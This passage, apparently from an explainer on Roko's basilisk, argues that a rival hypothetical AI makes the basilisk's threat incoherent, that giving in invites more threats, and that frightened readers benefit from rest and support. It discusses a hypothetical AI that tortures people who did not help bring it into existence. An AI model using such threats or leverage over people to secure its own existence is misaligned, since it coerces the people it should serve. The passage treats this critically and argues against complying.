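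If the first AI can't keep the second one out, arriving later may be an advantage. Suppose A comes first and is halfway through punishing those who held back when B arrives, stops it, and punishes A's helpers in full. If the two full punishments are equally bad, those who held back suffer half as much as those who helped. If A finishes before B arrives, both groups receive equally bad punishments, but the helpers are also worse off by $h$. Either way, someone sure of this order of events would do better to hold back.

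The worried user feared that the basilisk had a different kind of advantage because it "got to me first", meaning that it was the first threat that came to mind. But a person who has heard of A can still think of B before doing anything about A. The order in which someone imagines two AIs also doesn't affect the order in which people build them.

### What a person should do

The possibility of B matters to people who still fear A despite the arguments about bluffing and refusing threats. To justify helping A, they would need good grounds to believe that A's threat outweighs B's by more than they would lose by helping. Neither the basilisk's fame nor an AI's general wish to exist gives them such grounds.

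They would also have to know what counts as helping. A donation to one company might speed up a competitor that copies its work, and a campaign for faster AI might provoke laws that slow it down. Giving in could also attract more threats. One participant compared it to Danegeld, the money English kings paid to Viking raiders, who then had a reason to come back. If several possible AIs can foresee that a person will obey whichever threat seems worst, each has a reason to make a worse threat than the others.

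More thinking may not resolve the worry for someone who is already frightened. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that the forum's moderators hear from a new worried user about once a month, and that explanations usually lead to another "but what if". It recommends sleep, exercise, a couple of long conversations with a friend, and a therapist if the anxiety persists.

If nobody can say which threat is greater, a person can still decide on ordinary grounds. Helping A takes money and time they could use for something else, and if the effort succeeds, it creates an AI that tortures people.
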